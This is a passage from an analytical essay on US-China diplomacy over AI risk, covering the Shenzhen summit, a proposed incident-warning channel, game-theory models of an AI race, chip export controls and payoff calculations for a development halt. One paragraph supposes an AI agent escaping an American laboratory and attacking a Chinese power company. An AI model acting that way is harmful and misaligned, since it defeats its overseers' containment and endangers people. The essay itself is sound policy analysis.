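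The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced promises but few details. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September, he had said the technology should be left as it was, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026).

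The evidence for the understanding that people should take part in military decisions comes mainly from Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House published it.

Talks alone are weak evidence against deadlock because governments may hold them for appearances, as Dulles's concerns in 1955 suggest. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 without reaching an agreement. But a warning channel could benefit both governments even if they want to keep racing.

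If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, the United States would want to warn China so that China did not mistake the attack for an act of war. It would want to do this even if China would never give such a warning in return, so this kind of emergency is close to a harmony game. Reporting a less dangerous failure, however, would reveal what American models can do and how badly a laboratory had contained them. Each government might therefore prefer to receive such reports without giving any, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma.

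Whether the channel needs enforcement therefore depends on which incidents it covers. In mid-November, neither the threshold for an alert nor the response to one was clear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and no public statement named the officials who would staff the channel.

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or different races

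Commentators who disagree about which game the two countries are playing often have different agreements in mind. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt. The reward for cooperation is partly avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict, and partly the gains from commerce.

Babic and Wong argue that a race is a contest for something only one side can enjoy, whereas many people can use the same AI model at once. A company can still exclude users, as OpenAI did when it cut off China. But whether AI models can be shared does not determine which game the two countries are playing. They could share every commercial model and still each prefer to be the only one with an autonomous air force. To show that the game is a stag hunt, Babic and Wong would need evidence that neither government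 wants an advantage over the other. Their argument is most convincing for preventing accidents and least convincing for the contest for leadership, where both governments openly seek an advantage.

*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that both countries would be safer if they held back, but that each speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other". That fear could also drive a race in a stag hunt, so this is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country would speed up even when it knew the other would hold back.

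There is some evidence that both governments would break an AI limit even if the other kept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. In September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither proves this, but both suggest that speed is attractive for more than defence.

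Capri's account of the wider contest is closer to deadlock. He thinks both governments put national economic interests ahead of AI safety, and that China uses the United Nations to promote its own standards and companies. He therefore wants middle powers such as Britain, Japan and Canada to build safety institutions themselves. If he is right about the two largest powers, those institutions could help with testing and common rules, but they could not make either power want to limit its own progress.

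Graylin doubts that the two countries are running the same race. He thinks the United States is pursuing AGI and superintelligence, while China concentrates on spreading cheap, adequate AI through its factories, its public services and the developing world. He criticises Washington for treating the competition as a prisoner's dilemma and calls the stag hunt a better model. He then suggests modelling commerce as a repeated stag hunt and national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

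In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, cooperating means not building superintelligence. Graylin instead treats superintelligence as the stag and everyday uses of AI as the hares, and he thinks the United States is making a mistake by hunting the stag alone. He wants both countries to concentrate on everyday uses first and pursue superintelligence together later, when they understand the risks better. The two proposals are similar for the next few years, but Graylin's agreement would eventually lead to a joint project that Katzke and Futerman's would forbid.

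In a stag hunt, a hunter who pursues the stag alone catches nothing, so Graylin's comparison works only if the United States would gain little by building superintelligence alone. He argues that any lead would be brief. He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, while the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work. A rival might therefore catch up before the armed forces could use the new system. But this holds only if progress stays gradual. If superintelligence could rapidly improve itself, a two-month lead might be enough for a large gain.

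If China is not trying to build superintelligence, it would lose little from a halt and might hold back regardless of what the United States did. But Alibaba has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, which suggests that the two countries' aims may not differ so clearly, although a company's aims are not necessarily its government's.

### What chips reveal about each side

A Chinese official could see the November rule as an attempt to keep China down, while an American official could see it as protection against dangerous Chinese models. A fearful government and an ambitious one would both impose such controls, so the controls are weak evidence of American motives.

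American exceptions to the controls are more informative. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee on sales. A government convinced that the next few years would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival useful chips for a share of the revenue. Either American leaders doubt that the race is so decisive, or some of them care more about the sales. KJZZ reports that the cabinet is divided, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he wants China to get only older chips, but that it will make its own if it gets none.

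China has been reluctant to buy H200s. Bessent confirmed in November that it had ordered few, although he thought its own chips were probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would take every good chip it could get, and Graylin concludes that Beijing is slowing its own laboratories. Beijing may fear that Washington will cut off supplies later, which the November rule made more plausible. Its reluctance suggests that it values independence more than speed. This is evidence that China is not rushing to build superintelligence, but it also suggests that China will not accept a lasting American lead.

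Both governments seem willing to discuss AI safety while they fight over chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule, yet three days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. Bessent said that keeping people in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

Some of what they say is probably posturing. Xi's calls for human control require little of China and may appeal to countries that worry about American companies. His calls would be more convincing if he had also offered to limit a Chinese project. Graylin points out that China already regulates its AI companies heavily, which slows them down. But many of those rules also help the government control information, so it would probably want them even if it did not fear superintelligence.

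Trump's refusal to slow AI development may also be posturing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the two countries discussing limits on AI while Trump publicly rejected them. A president can reassure investors by promising never to slow down and still accept a narrow agreement with one rival.

The preferences of other politicians in Washington matter too, not just Trump's. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A future government that shared her view might prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race, even if Trump does not.

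### Why the leader and the follower may disagree

In the earlier example, a safe win was worth 10, a rival's safe win −5 and a disaster −90, and each country had an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both race. If the risk of disaster is d, a mutual race is worth 7 − 97d to the United States and −2 − 88d to China.

The terms of a halt also matter. A halt that left neither side with an advantage would be worth 0 to both. One that froze the American lead might be worth 3 to the United States and −3 to China. The table gives the risk of disaster above which each country would want the halt, and the higher risk above which it would no longer gain by breaking the halt while the other kept it.

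| Terms of the halt | US wants it | China wants it | US would not cheat | China would not cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage to either | Above 7.2% | At any risk | Above 10% | Above 10% |
| American lead frozen | Above 4.1% | Above 1.1% | Above 7% | Above 13% |

At a risk of 3 per cent, China would want either kind of halt and the United States would want neither, so they could not agree. At a risk of 8 per cent, both would want a halt that froze the American lead, but the United States would have stag hunt preferences and China would have prisoner's dilemma preferences. China could therefore sincerely ask for a halt and still be more likely than the United States to break it. This assumes that China could build superintelligence alone if the United States stopped.

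The size of the lead affects American preferences too. If export controls raised the American chance of winning to 90 per cent, the United States would want a halt without advantage only if the risk exceeded 8.6 per cent, rather than 7.2. If the countries were level, the threshold would be 2.7 per cent. A halt therefore looks easier to reach on Graylin's estimate of a two- or three-month gap than on ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. But governments act on their own estimates, and Trump has said the United States is leading "by a lot".

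A freeze on AI would favour the leading country, as Churchill's naval holiday would have, so it is harder to attribute American reluctance to a fear of losing its lead. The reluctance makes more sense if American leaders expect their lead to grow, doubt that China would comply or think the risk of disaster is low.

### Offers that would separate fear from ambition

Each government could learn more about its rival's preferences by making an offer that met the rival's stated objection. Bessent says that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because the United States needs protection from dangerous Chinese models. Beijing could offer to keep its largest training runs below the American level and admit inspectors if the United States accepted a limit of its own. The American lead would survive, and Chinese models would be less of a threat. If fear drives American policy, Washington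 should be interested. If Washington instead raised a new objection, such as lost profits, deadlock would be the better explanation.

Washington could test China by offering better chips for data centres that accepted monitoring. A Chinese government that wanted limits on AI but feared losing its chip supply might accept, especially if the deal guaranteed deliveries for several years. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that China was determined to win with its own chips, or only that it did not want foreign inspectors to learn its military secrets.

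Smaller offers would reveal less about a government's preferences. A government that never meant to let a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to. The two governments could also end up giving up nothing under the Shenzhen understanding, because they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar notes. If they defined "major" so narrowly that it excluded drone swarms and cyberattacks, both could comply without changing their plans.

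A law would be stronger evidence than a verbal understanding. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. An administration that wanted to keep machines out of major decisions regardless of what China did would have a reason to support such a law, while one that wanted only to restrain China would prefer to keep its own options open. China could give similar evidence by publishing binding rules for its armed forces, though outsiders would find it harder to check whether commanders followed them.

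The incident channel will be tested when a laboratory has a serious failure that the other country has not noticed. A prompt warning would put the reporting government at a disadvantage by exposing a weakness it could have hidden. If a government reported only what journalists had already discovered, its reports would reveal little about its willingness to cooperate.

The next trade dispute may also show how much the two countries value exchanging warnings about AI. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed and both countries kept exchanging warnings, that would be good evidence that they value the warnings for their own sake. If either country suspended the channel in protest at tariffs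 or chip controls, that would show it thought it could do without them.
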